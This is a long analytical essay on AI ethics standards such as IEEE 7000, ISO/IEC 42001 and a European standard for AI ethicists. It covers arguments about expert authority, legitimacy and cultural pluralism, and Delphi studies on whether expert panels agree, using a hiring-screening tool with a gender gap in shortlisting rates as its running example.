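The most detailed figures on IEEE 7000 come from its developers and concern the method, not certification. Spiekermann and Winkler report that stakeholders in three case studies each identified 16 to 19 values on average. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students found 54 ways the platform might violate values and 63 values it might promote. The method reportedly detects ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. After a project on UNICEF's Yoma platform, the platform's chief technology officer expected an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system and would "definitely use" the method again.

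These numbers are counts of harms that people foresaw, and a longer list doesn't show that users suffered fewer of them. Timing also matters. In a telemedicine case, Spiekermann and Winkler found that management had limited willingness to change a business purpose that was already fixed.

Certificates that mention IEEE 7000 can apply to AI systems or to people. TÜV SÜD, another certifier, spent about a year on an assessment under IEEE's CertifAIEd scheme and completed it in summer 2024, according to its press release on PresseBox. The scheme assesses AI systems against criteria for accountability, privacy, algorithmic bias and transparency, which are derived from IEEE 7000. Austrian Standards' *Value-based engineering ambassador* certificate is for people who have mastered the method, and it gives a buyer no information about the product they work on.

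ISO/IEC 42001 is becoming part of the European system. The Slovenian Institute for Standardization's *Information technology* (2026) is an edition of the standard's European version. The German employer still shouldn't read a certificate as proof of compliance with the AI Act, which has a separate standard for quality management, EN 18286. Under terms like TÜV Rheinland's, the certificate most clearly changes work inside the vendor's firm, but an audit of the management system doesn't measure whether applicants fare better.

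### Ethical disclosure by default

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the vendor sets the limit and largely decides who sees the figures. Laux and colleagues would take both decisions away from the vendor. They want any standard on an ethical topic to require the vendor to produce and disclose a minimum set of tests and documents in a common form. This "ethical disclosure by default" would go beyond the reporting duties in the draft AI Act that they examined. The left-hand column below follows their list of evidence, and the right-hand column applies it to the screening software.

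| Kind of evidence | What the vendor might have to disclose |
|---|---|
| Bias tests and corrections | The shortlisting rates of 0.30 for men and 0.24 for women, and any steps taken to narrow the gap |
| Fairness measures | Whether similar applicants get similar scores, and whether a score changes when only the applicant's sex does |
| Explanations | What affects the ranking in general, and why a particular applicant ranked low |
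| Data and model documentation | Where the training data came from, who labelled it and what the model's known limits are |
| Impact assessments | The effects on equality and privacy that the vendor foresaw |
| Records of ethical decisions | Why the vendor chose this model, and who reviewed the choice |

The employer could request this material, and so could applicants, civil society groups acting for them, lawyers, courts and regulators. Each standard would specify who is entitled to what.

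The model for this is EU equality law, in which courts usually decide case by case what equality requires rather than apply a fixed numerical limit. Wachter and others had earlier proposed a standard set of statistical evidence for cases of automated discrimination, so that judges would see the same kinds of figures in every case but remain free to interpret them. Laux and colleagues extend the idea to other decision-makers and compare it to how hospitals and universities already handle ethical dilemmas.

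The committee still has to make some value judgements when it standardises disclosure. If the compulsory tests cover sex and age but not caste, an Indian applicant will find it harder to show caste discrimination, however much the vendor discloses. Still, experts who disagree about the right limit may be able to agree on a long list of tests, because adding a measure doesn't force anyone to give up their own.

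A harder problem is that some local decision-makers have no better claim to decide than the vendor. Laux and colleagues object to providers setting ethical limits because providers lack political legitimacy. But their list of local stakeholders includes organisations that use AI, and a private employer is no more a democratic body than a software company. The employer may know more about the jobs and the applicants, but it also has an interest in hiring cheaply and quickly.

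The applicants have the opposite problem, with a strong interest in the outcome but little power over it. In the report on trustworthiness adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, SC 42 contrasts a doctor, who can judge an AI system's diagnosis, with a job applicant, who may struggle to understand a rejection. Sending that applicant a table of fairness measures often won't help much, and the applicant can't choose the employer's software.

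Laux and colleagues partly answer this, because lawyers, civil society groups and regulators could request the evidence too. One organisation that understands the figures could act for thousands of applicants who don't. But a right to see test results would not be enough to get the system changed without a law to invoke and a court or regulator willing to enforce it. The German applicant can rely on EU equality law and the AI Act, while one in India, which has no AI-specific law, would have to find another legal basis for a complaint. Even if a common disclosure standard gave both applicants the same evidence, their legal options would depend on where they live.

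## The case against letting expert consensus settle ethical requirements

Some critics think an applicant's options should depend on local law. They believe no panel or committee should decide what counts as fair treatment for people in São Paulo, Berlin and Delhi, however many experts agree. Their three arguments concern expertise, legitimacy and cultural pluralism, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

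### Expertise without authority

Knowing how AI works lets someone predict what a system will do, and knowing moral theory helps them analyse a dilemma, but neither entitles them to decide what other people must accept. An expert panel can offer only these two kinds of knowledge, so its agreement can't settle how the screening vendor ought to treat applicants.

Expert consensus is easiest to accept on technical questions. An engineer can calculate that shortlisting ten more women would cut the gap from 0.06 to 0.05, and can estimate how many less suitable people would then reach an interview. Whether the trade is worth making is an ethical question. *Policy-Development and Deference to Moral Experts* (Elster, 2023) describes a "standard view" on which experts supply facts and politicians weigh them. During the pandemic, for example, experts could estimate how closing schools would affect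 infections and children's mental health, but the decision belonged to politicians.

Moral philosophers are a harder case, because moral questions are their subject. The classic defence of their expertise is Peter Singer's *Moral Experts* (1972). In Singer's example, someone deciding whether to eat meat has to find out how animals suffer and how a vegetarian diet affects health, work out which facts matter, combine them with a moral view, and guard against bias from their liking for meat. He reasons that someone with practice in moral argument and plenty of time should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone with neither.

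*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, the vast majority of whom believed in moral expertise. They widely accepted that philosophers are better at analysing moral problems. They were more divided on whether philosophers are also better at judging them, though most thought so. But the interviewees in *Philosophers in research ethics committees* did not see themselves as ethics experts, although the committees had recruited them for their background in ethics.

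Even if moral experts exist, a standards body needs some way to recognise them. Anyone can check how often a weather forecaster has been right about rain, but as Elster points out, moral experts have no such record, because no later event will show that a gap of 0.06 was fair. The philosopher David Enoch proposes a substitute. He imagines someone who supports each new war at first and turns against it weeks later, while a colleague, Alon, opposes it from the start. When the next war begins, this person has good reason to trust Alon's judgement over their own. Dowding (2023), in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, replies that Alon has merely kept a cool head, since the only evidence that Alon was right is the other person's later judgement. If people recognise experts by their own considered views, an Indian trade union and a German employer whose views differ would pick different experts.

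Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, also has doubts, because moral theories are themselves anchored in the common-sense morality that ordinary people already command. Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, rejects this argument. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. Estlund calls the inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors are entitled to operate mainly because patients consent, but most citizens have never consented to be governed by experts.

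European standards writers have nevertheless tried to specify who the experts are. In September 2025, JTC 21 circulated a draft standard, prEN 18274, CEN's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025). It lists what an AI ethicist should know and be able to do, from ethical theory to auditing and mediation, and JTC 21 intends it as the basis for a certification scheme. The drafters chose the competences after consulting companies, government agencies, NGOs and consumer associations, but set no proficiency levels. The final version has been in force in Estonia since 17 August 2026, according to EVS's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026), which lists no EU law that the standard supports.

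The draft accepts most of what the sceptics say. It describes AI ethicists as "advisors rather than judges of what is ethically correct" and leaves final decisions to an organisation's leadership and "relevant stakeholders". It requires moral deliberation to come from an internal committee, never from ethicists alone. The screening vendor could therefore hire a certified ethicist, be told that a gap of 0.06 was too wide, and sell the product anyway. The applicants would probably never find out, because the draft binds ethicists to strict confidentiality, although they are also meant to help protect whistle-blowers.

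Defenders of expert consensus can reply that experts should only advise. A panel can publish its reasons and let employers, judges and politicians weigh them. Elster sees two difficulties. Some moral arguments are so complex that politicians must either defer to the expert or ignore the advice. Experts also can't avoid this problem by only working out what follows from values that politicians already hold, because the same values are usually compatible with several policies. For example, an employer who believes in equal opportunity still doesn't know whether 0.06 is acceptable.

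Elster's solution is to base public decisions only on arguments that non-experts can follow. The justification for the contrast ratio in the web accessibility guidelines arguably meets that condition. A limit on the shortlisting gap would need one that an applicant could follow as easily.

Experts can also have what Dowding calls governance authority, which doesn't depend on moral insight. People accept a coordinator because having one is better than having none, and ethics committees get their power from their legal mandate and knowledge of the rules. Governance authority is enough to settle which shortlisting rate to divide by which, since almost any answer will do if everyone uses it. Setting a threshold involves more than coordination, so it matters who gave the experts their mandate and how far it extends.

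### Handing value choices to private bodies

Critics say the European Commission's mandate to CEN and CENELEC covers choices the EU should have kept for itself. They argue that nobody can apply the AI Act's requirements without choosing between values, that companies will in practice follow the choices made in harmonised standards, and that the people affected cannot hold the private bodies that write those standards to account. If rules that affect people's rights should come from accountable institutions, the EU was wrong to delegate these choices.

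Veale's *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act* goes through the Commission's original proposal article by article to show how many value-laden choices it involves. The proposal required developers, for instance, to state what their data were supposed to measure, and Veale notes that using school grades to measure achievement rests on a contestable assumption. A vendor that trains its software on past hiring decisions likewise assumes that the right people were hired. The proposal also required that humans be able to oversee a system, which means someone must decide how low a system's confidence must be before it warns its user. A standards body that sets the threshold itself, say by requiring a red warning at 80% confidence, makes a value judgement. If it leaves the figure to the provider, Veale thinks it has hardly written a standard at all.

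Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) argue in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that companies will follow these standards. Providers may in theory interpret the law themselves, but following a harmonised standard is cheaper and safer. Under the draft, most providers of high-risk systems would also assess their own conformity, so no outside certifier would check whether the standard was strict enough. They conclude that standardisation is arguably where the "real rule-making" will happen.

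On accountability, they point out that consumer organisations lack the money to take part properly, that most affected communities have no experience of standards work, and that the European Parliament has no binding veto over the results. The standards themselves usually cost a few hundred euros each. (In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, so this complaint may lose some of its force.)

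The argument also has a legal version. Under the Meroni doctrine, from a 1958 case, EU institutions may not delegate wide discretionary powers to outside bodies. The system of harmonised standards has depended on courts not treating standards bodies as rule-makers. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius see the Court slowly recognising that these bodies do make rules and should face judicial review. But if they make rules, the Commission may have delegated its power unlawfully. The AI Act makes this problem more visible because it brings fundamental rights into a system designed for product safety.

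A standards body could reply that it has always made value judgements. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius themselves say that ordinary safety standards involve choices about acceptable risk, and few people object to private experts writing the standard for trampolines. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet, 2024) explains that rights are different because whether a system violates them depends heavily on context and needs a court to decide. Following a technical standard therefore cannot certify that a system doesn't violate someone's rights. Gornet still thinks standards can encourage good practice.

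Society does let one group of experts turn vague principles into detailed rules, namely doctors. AI guidelines have converged on principles much like those of medical ethics, which makes the comparison tempting. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that medicine has four things AI development lacks:

- **A common aim.** Doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas a software company's main duty is to its shareholders.
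- **A professional history.** Medicine developed its norms over centuries, often after disasters. The Nuremberg Code, for example, followed Nazi experiments on human beings.
- **Proven ways of turning principles into practice.** Ethics committees and professional boards work through difficult cases and build up precedents.
- **Accountability.** A negligent doctor can be sued or lose the licence to practise.

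The screening vendor has a customer, the employer, but no equivalent of a patient. The applicant's interests may conflict with those of both companies, so Mittelstadt expects the interpretation of principles to be competitive, whereas in medicine it is cooperative.

Mittelstadt's most important point for standards is that even universal agreement on a principle doesn't justify the norms and requirements experts derive from it, because each step involves a further moral choice that needs its own defence. The three employers' agreement that the software must be fair therefore doesn't support any particular measure of fairness, let alone a limit of 0.05.

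The comparison with medicine has held up less well. In 2019 Mittelstadt could say that AI had no unified regulatory framework, but the AI Act has since given the EU one. Medicine may also be a weaker model than it looks. Shea (2024) argues in *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics* that hospital ethics based on professional consensus can't escape moral pluralism either. Still, no legal reform has given the vendor a doctor's duty to the applicant. Mittelstadt's later disclosure proposal, with Laux and Wachter, doesn't depend on such a duty.

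The best reply to the argument from legitimacy is that legislators cannot write test procedures for every kind of AI system and revise them whenever the technology changes. *Standardised bias* describes the appeal of keeping the law general and leaving the detail to more agile bodies, which also gives companies legal certainty and makes it easier to work with partners abroad. Elected legislators chose this arrangement, and the presumption of conformity can be rebutted.

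The EU has also tried to widen participation. In its draft request, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to include human rights expertise and civil society, according to CEPS (2023), though some critics thought this was far from enough. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the start to the first standard under the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But that standard is about quality management, so ANEC's involvement is weak evidence of how consumers would fare in an argument over a fairness threshold.

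These replies are convincing when experts decide the details of a test, but weak when they decide what result is acceptable. In *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, similarly accepts that harmonised standards help providers comply with technical requirements uniformly, but opposes delegating decisions to the standards bodies. The objection is also much weaker against a standard such as IEEE 7000, which a company can ignore without losing a legal advantage.

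### One tradition's picture of the person

Even if a parliament approved every line of an AI standard, critics from relational and decolonial schools of thought could still object to exporting it. They argue that every definition of an ethical property assumes some picture of the person it protects, and that the prevailing picture, of a separate individual who reasons, chooses and holds rights, comes from European philosophy. If people elsewhere have good reasons to understand themselves differently, a universal standard would impose one tradition on all the others.

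Sabelo Mhlambi makes this case in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020). Mhlambi argues that AI research inherited the Western idea that rationality makes someone a person. Europeans long used that idea to deny full standing to colonised people and to women, whom they judged less rational. Ubuntu instead ties each person's humanity to that of others. On this view, a system can do wrong by damaging relationships between people, even if it treats every individual consistently. Mhlambi therefore objects to excluding marginalised communities from design, trading in personal data and concentrating power, as well as to bias.

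Abeba Birhane's *Algorithmic Injustice* (2021) draws on Ubuntu, Black feminist thought and work in cognitive science that treats people as inseparable from their surroundings. Birhane asks designers to start with the people a system harms most, to put understanding ahead of prediction, and to recognise that algorithms help to create the social order they seem only to describe. On this view, what counts as fair keeps changing. Given shortlisting rates of 0.30 and 0.24, Birhane would presumably first ask why women score lower and how the software will affect the jobs women apply for in future. Adjusting the scores until the gap reached 0.05 would not answer either question.

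In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Mohamed, Png and Isaac focus more on power than on personhood. They use "coloniality" for relations of domination that outlast formal colonial rule, and they find such relations in AI, for example when poorly paid workers label data or companies test products in countries with weaker protections. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, tested its tools on elections in Kenya and Nigeria before using them in richer countries. Mohamed and colleagues apply the same analysis to AI governance, in which a few countries write rules that the rest are expected to adopt. They call for "reverse tutelage", in which people at the centre of the industry learn from those at its margins.

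How far these objections count against a common standard depends on what it standardises. They count most against thresholds, because a single worldwide limit would fix something that keeps changing and leave little room for local history. They also apply to definitions that cover only harm to individuals, but a committee can correct that by adding harm to communities and relationships. ISO/IEC 42001 already requires organisations to consider groups and society. Measurement methods are less of a problem, since a follower of Ubuntu can find the gap in shortlisting rates informative without treating it as all there is to fairness. Common procedures may even help these critics, because Birhane's demand to start with the people most affected could become a requirement.

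The decolonial objection is harder to meet by redrafting, because it concerns how a standard is made. A rule on recording where data came from doesn't obviously assume a particular view of what a person is. But if Indian and Brazilian experts had no real part in writing it, Mohamed and colleagues would still object, and only a change in who holds power would meet their objection. The European standard for AI ethicists illustrates the risk. Its final version, BSI's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026), lists "a strong understanding of European values" among the competences. That makes sense for work in Europe, but if the certificate became the standard qualification for AI ethicists worldwide, a specialist in Ubuntu would have to learn European values, while European colleagues could ignore Ubuntu.

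Defenders of common standards can answer that traditions contain disagreement and influence one another. African philosophers, for example, disagree about the relational view. Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that a community makes someone a person, and Kwame Gyekye replied that this left too little room for individual rights. Non-Europeans also helped write the main statement of those rights, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Hansa Mehta, an Indian delegate, is widely credited with changing "all men" to "all human beings" in its first article.

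A further reply, which seems stronger, is that people sometimes need protection from their own communities. An applicant from a low caste may want to be judged as an individual because the people nearby insist on treating them as a member of a group. A standard that deferred to local relationships could fail that applicant. Birhane's approach has an answer, since it begins with those who suffer most rather than with whoever speaks for the community. But that is a moral principle meant to hold everywhere, so accepting it seems to mean accepting that some common ground is legitimate.

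### What the critics would put in its place

Critics of expert consensus still have to say who should decide, and those who stress legitimacy usually name legislatures. Estlund explains why a democratic decision could bind people who think it mistaken. Fairness alone isn't enough, because a coin toss is fair but nobody would accept laws made that way. A jury's verdict binds even when it is wrong, because trials tend to reach the right answer and reasonable people can accept that they do. Estlund argues that the same is true of democratic law-making. If a parliament set the limit at 0.05, the vendor would therefore have a moral reason to comply, even if 0.06 were the better figure.

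Legislatures are slow and national, so three parliaments may choose three different limits. The AI Act will have taken seven years to go from proposal to full effect, and it still leaves the detail to others. A majority can also be content with a rule that harms a minority, and some countries have no legislature that fits Estlund's description. Treaty negotiations can be as exclusive as any standards committee. According to CEPS, delegations drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention sidelined civil society groups, reportedly at the request of the United States, which was only an observer. Courts, which Gornet would rely on for questions of rights, understand the particular case better, but they usually can't rule until someone has suffered harm and brought a claim.

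Citizens' assemblies could bring in people whom standards committees rarely reach. Organisers select members by lottery, give them time to hear evidence, and ask them for recommendations. In 2024, Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen citizens to discuss AI in the EU. An assembly could reasonably consider how large a shortlisting gap is tolerable, since answering that takes judgement more than mathematics. But its members depend on experts to brief them, so whoever picks the experts influences the result. Estlund's question applies here too, because being chosen by lottery doesn't give anyone authority over others. An assembly needs a mandate from a body that already has authority, and most assemblies can only advise.

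Regional standards would be the most natural remedy for the complaint about pluralism, and Europe has gone furthest in writing its own. They would let African or Latin American bodies start from their own traditions and laws. But they would also bring back much of the cost of multiple testing, and they would favour rich regions, since a Brazilian vendor that wants German customers must meet European rules whatever Brazil decides. People within a region also disagree about morality. Menkiti and Gyekye disagreed though both were West African, and an Indian standard on hiring would have to deal with disagreements about caste within India.

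## Whether Delphi panels agree once the questions become specific

To find out how far experts disagree about an ethical requirement, researchers usually run a Delphi study, an anonymous survey with several rounds. The comparisons of ethics guidelines counted shared headings such as transparency, but Delphi panellists vote on whole sentences. Their votes can show how much experts still agree when "transparency" becomes a specific requirement for vendors.

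### How a Delphi study runs

The Delphi method dates from the 1950s, when the US military wanted the collective judgement of experts without the faults of a round-table discussion, according to *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* (2026). Anonymous written answers were meant to keep strong personalities from dominating and the other experts from slipping into groupthink.

The development of CONSORT-AI, a checklist of what researchers should report about clinical trials of AI, is a good example of the steps in a Delphi process. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) describes it. Delphi organisers choose panellists for their expertise, not to form a representative sample. Liu and colleagues invited 169 people, from statisticians to patients, some of whom were suggested by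 others.

In the first round of a classic Delphi study, experts list issues in their own words and the organisers sort the answers into items. Many organisers now draft the items themselves from published work and call the result a "modified" Delphi. Liu and colleagues drafted 29 items before they invited the panel, which later proposed 12 more. Drafting items in advance saves time, but it gives the organisers a lot of control over what the panel can agree to.

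The panel then rates each item. In Liu and colleagues' study, 103 people used a scale from 1 to 9, on which 7 to 9 meant "important and critical". Members normally see the group's ratings and comments before rating the items again, and this study's second round received 91 responses. The organisers then apply a consensus rule. Here, 31 panel members met for two days, discussed each item and voted anonymously by keypad, and an item needed 80% of the vote to be included. The finished checklist has 14 items, all about what a trial report should disclose.

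Organisers can end a Delphi study when the ratings stop changing much, though many fix the number of rounds in advance. They need not end it just because the panellists agree. *Information and counselling on post-mortem reproduction* (2026), a survey of fertility specialists, treated the remaining disagreements as findings too.

Delphi studies have no standard rule for consensus. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* cites a review in which most Delphi studies had no formal criterion, although the majority reported a consensus. In health research, organisers typically ask for 70% to 80% agreement, according to *Information and counselling on post-mortem reproduction*. Others use averages, as in *A Chinese Expert Consensus on the Artificial Intelligence Proficiency of Medical Students* (2026), which required a mean of at least 4 out of 5 and a coefficient of variation (the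 standard deviation divided by the mean) below 0.25.

### One set of ratings under five rules

Suppose ten experts rate, on a scale from 1 to 9, how important this requirement is for the screening software: "The shortlisting rates for men and women must differ by no more than 0.05." Their ratings after the last round are 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 6, 5 and 3.

Seven of the ten panellists rate it at 7 or above, which is exactly 70%. Another common test of consensus is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the ratings. The median of the five lowest ratings is 6 and the median of the five highest is 8, so the interquartile range is 2.

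| Rule | What the ten ratings give | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% rate it 7 or above | 70% | Consensus |
| At least 80% rate it 7 or above | 70% | No consensus |
| Interquartile range of at most 1 | 2 | No consensus |
| At least 70% rate it 8 or 9 | 40% | No consensus |
| Keep it unless 75% are against (4 or below) | 10% against | Item stays in |

(The coefficient of variation would be 0.24 or 0.26, on either side of the Chinese study's limit, depending on which of two common formulas for the standard deviation the organisers used.)

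Suppose the three lowest ratings all come from the panel's Indian members, and the other seven from Brazilians and Germans. Under the 70% rule the organisers would still report a consensus, even though no Indian member supported the item. The Indian members may think that a limit for sex is little use without one for caste, or that 0.05 is too strict, and the ratings don't show which. If the organisers had recruited three more Indian experts who gave the same ratings, support would have been 7 out of 13, or 54%, and the item would have failed. Because a pooled percentage depends heavily on who is invited, a standards committee that wants to use it should ask for the figures by region.

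### The SHERPA study

SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI and big data, ran a three-round Delphi study in 2019 and 2020 to find out what experts would tackle first. Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023) report in *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* that their most striking finding was the lack of clear consensus.

The team drew up a list of 1,200 experts and invited 231 of them. Many came from the project's own stakeholder board, contact list and partners, according to the project's longer account, *Delphi Study Report* (Santiago, Stahl and colleagues, 2020). The first round brought in 145 responses, but only 41 contained enough to analyse. The second round had 26 usable responses and the third and final round had 43, so at least 17 people in the final round had given no usable answer in the second.

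In the first round, respondents named ethical issues and ways of dealing with them. Lack of transparency came up 19 times, and bias and lack of privacy 17 times each, much as in the published guidelines. Among existing measures, respondents mentioned regulation most often. The team added ideas from its other research, for a total of 52 measures, which the second-round respondents rated from 1 to 5 for desirability, feasibility and probability. The 15 measures with the highest averages advanced to the final round, and none was a law or regulation. Many averages differed by less than the margin of error, so chance may have decided which measures near the cutoff advanced.

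The final 43 respondents could each choose three of the fifteen options for immediate action. The most popular choice, methods for testing AI systems systematically, got 16 votes (37%). Frameworks and toolkits for developers got 13, and dialogue with stakeholders got 10. Even those who chose testing had different ideas about who should organise it, from "global experts" to "industries".

Stahl and colleagues offer two explanations. First, "AI" covers so many technologies that it may be a poor starting point, and some issues people raise under that heading, such as inequality, are much wider than AI. Second, the issues and remedies depend on one another, so it may not make sense to rank them separately. For instance, a law may rely on a standard, and protecting personal data can affect discrimination. They suggest that later studies look at a particular technique or a field such as finance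 or medicine. They also warn that most of the invited experts were European and that a panel from elsewhere might answer differently.

The study's design probably also contributed to the low agreement. Stahl and colleagues set no numerical consensus rule, and the final question made high agreement very unlikely. Respondents made 117 choices in total, and a measure needed 35 votes to reach 80%, so at most three of the fifteen measures could have reached it. The panel also never answered the same question twice. Members rated the measures in one round and picked favourites in the next, so they had no chance to reconsider their picks after seeing the group's.

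For these reasons the study is weak evidence that experts can't agree on ethical requirements. The 52 measures averaged 3.99 out of 5 for desirability, which suggests that respondents liked most of them. They disagreed about which should come first, but a committee writing a standard on testing doesn't need to settle that. SHERPA didn't treat the panel's ranking as final. Regulatory measures scored lowest, but Santiago and colleagues report that the project would recommend stronger EU regulation and an EU agency for AI.

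### Panels that did agree

Panels on narrower subjects, most of them in healthcare, have reported much more agreement. *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models* (Seringa, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel on AI that uses patients' own reports and data from devices such as smartwatches. The 27 panellists endorsed 55 of 63 recommendations.

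Two larger projects drew on many more countries. Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues (2023), in *FUTURE-AI*, spent two years and seven rounds on a guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare, which ended with 30 recommended practices. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, report on STANDING Together, a project that produced 29 recommendations on documenting and using health data. (More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to STANDING Together, but that figure includes people who took part only in interviews or a public consultation. The Delphi panel had 194 members from 25 countries.)

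Martinez-Martin (2026), in *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, convened a much smaller panel to discuss trials of AI that screens for disease without a specialist's oversight. The test case was a tool that looks for diabetic eye disease in young people. Outside healthcare, Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, asked experts which principles an AI system that teaches should embody.

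| Study | Field | Panel and countries | Consensus rule | Agreed | Level of a standard reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl and colleagues | AI and big data in general | 26 to 43 usable responses per round, mainly European invitees | No number set | Top measure chosen by 16 of 43 | None (policy priorities) |
| Seringa and colleagues | Patient-generated data in health AI | 27 people from 7 European countries, 21 of them from Portugal | 80% agree | 55 of 63 items | Procedure |
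| Lekadir and colleagues | Health AI | 117 people from 50 countries | Over 90% to go forward from the first survey, then a final vote | All 30 items, each with under 5% against | Procedure |
| Alderman and colleagues | Health datasets | 194 people from 25 countries | Surveys: out if 75% are against. Meeting: in if 70% are for | 29 items from 32 candidates | Procedure, mainly disclosure |
| Martinez-Martin | Trials of autonomous AI | 14 people, countries not listed | 80% agree | 9 statements, with 2 moderate and 4 divisive | Procedure |
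| Autenrieth | AI in education | 23 people, study in German | 70% rate it 8 or 9, and interquartile range of at most 1 | 29 of 48 items | None (teaching principles) |

None of these panels set an ethical threshold, though two agreed that someone should. In Seringa and colleagues' panel, 89% supported an item calling for "predefined thresholds" that would trigger the retraining of a model. Under Martinez-Martin's recommendations, each trial should define in advance how large a difference in performance between groups would require changes to the system or rule out using it. In recruitment, a similar rule would require the screening vendor to choose its limit before measuring the gap. This would be useful because the vendor couldn't choose a limit of 0.07 after finding a gap of 0.06, but it could still choose any limit in advance.

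Agreeing on vocabulary also takes work. Starke, Gille and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, brought together 18 experts, 16 of them based in Europe, for a workshop followed by written rounds (a looser process than a Delphi study). The experts agreed to treat trust as a context-dependent relationship between two parties and adopted a framework of five questions for analysing it. One of these, "What makes AI trustworthy?", is roughly the question a buyer would have wanted the experts to answer.

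### Narrow fields and vague items

Stahl and colleagues suggest the simplest explanation for the contrast with SHERPA, which is that a narrower field makes agreement easier. The health panels fit this explanation, since a panel discussing an eye-screening tool at least has the same object in mind. But Lekadir and colleagues started with medical imaging, widened the guideline to healthcare in general partway through, and still reached near-unanimity. Autenrieth's panel had one field and split on 19 of its 48 items. It agreed on all seven items about how people learn, such as treating mistakes as opportunities, and on none of the four about emotions and the senses.

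Healthcare may also be a field where agreement is unusually easy. Mittelstadt argues that medicine has a common aim, the patient's interests, and most members of these panels could take that aim for granted. None of the panels considered recruitment, where the employer, the vendor and the applicant want different things.

Vague wording explains more of the agreement. Lekadir and colleagues report that respondents to their first survey especially criticised items that named specific methods instead of giving general guidance, and the team dropped the most criticised items. Members later argued over whether outsiders should carry out clinical evaluations, which many thought impractical in poorer settings, and over routine tests against deliberate attacks on the system. After four online meetings, neither became a separate requirement. One practice the team kept is to evaluate potential biases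 and correct them "when needed". The vendor could follow this practice with a gap of 0.06 or 0.16 if it decided that no correction was needed. The accompanying text mentions several fairness measures, including statistical parity, but does not specify which to use.

Seringa and colleagues' results allow a closer test, because the same 27 people voted on both general and specific versions of similar ideas.

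| General version | Support | More specific version | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI systems transparent and accountable so that patients understand how their data are used | 96.3% | Regularly publish reports on the system's performance | 66.7% |
| Document development well and share it openly with "relevant stakeholders" | 92.6% | Make information on training databases and statistical methods public | 77.8% |
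| Give patients a right to an explanation | 88.9% | Give patients a way to contest results they disagree with | 70.4% |

In each pair, support fell below the 80% threshold when the item specified who would receive what, or what a patient could do next. Seringa and colleagues suggest that panellists worried about feasibility, intellectual property and the risk that the public would misread technical information. Six of the eight failed items would have given patients or the public more information or more of a say. The panel had eight members from technology companies and two patient representatives. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can tell whether the two groups voted differently.

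However, specific items can reach consensus. CONSORT-AI requires trial reports to state which version of an algorithm the researchers used. Seringa and colleagues' panel unanimously supported training staff in cybersecurity. When Autenrieth reworded six disputed items and added concrete examples, two reached consensus. Examples can help people notice that they agree in substance.

The items that fail to reach consensus seem to be those where a precise answer would leave somebody worse off, or where panel members hold different values. Autenrieth's question about emotional support is a clear example of different values. Given two concrete versions, 8 of 17 experts wanted the AI to recognise a student's stress and refer the student to a human, one wanted it to give support directly, and 8 said both were appropriate, depending on the context. Everyone could understand the options, and better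 wording would not have produced agreement.

Developers can still ship a product that favours one answer when a panel is split. Autenrieth also gave GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, thousands of choices between teaching scenarios. The model chose scenarios about emotions and the senses in 60% of their comparisons, more often than those on any other topic, although the experts disagreed most about this one.

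### Loose rules and like-minded panels

Some of the difference between panels comes from their rules for what counts as agreement. Two of the eight items that Seringa and colleagues rejected fell short by a single vote. Based on their published figures, they would have reported agreement on 62 of their 63 items (98%) with a threshold of 70%, but on only 36 (57%) with a threshold of 90%. The lower figure is slightly below the 60% that Autenrieth reports under a strict rule, so the Portuguese-led panel may not have been much more united than the German one, although the two studies used different scales and can't be compared exactly.

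Unlike most Delphi surveys, the STANDING Together surveys dropped an item only if at least 75% of respondents voted to exclude it, so an item that 74% opposed would have gone forward. A meeting of 26 people in Birmingham later decided which items to include, and each item needed 70% support, or 19 votes. The panel of 194 commented on the recommendations and could have excluded some, but the 70% threshold applied only to the meeting.

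The results of Martinez-Martin's study are also uncertain because only ten people completed the second survey. Each person counted for ten percentage points, so a statement with 80% support would have dropped from "strong" to "moderate" agreement if one supporter had changed their mind.

No plausible rule would have rescued SHERPA's 37%, though, and a loose rule can't account for the fact that fewer than 5% of Lekadir and colleagues' experts opposed any item. For that result, it matters more who the experts were. The 117 voters belonged to the consortium that was writing the guideline. People who thought the project misguided had little reason to join, and those who joined had an interest in seeing it finished. The organisers did bring in 44 newcomers, including patient advocates and more people from Africa, Latin America and Asia, but only in the sixth round, when the 30 recommendations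 already existed and the team had drafted the paper. (Low opposition may also overstate support. In the sixth round, members could answer "neutral" or "no opinion", and neither counts as disagreement.)

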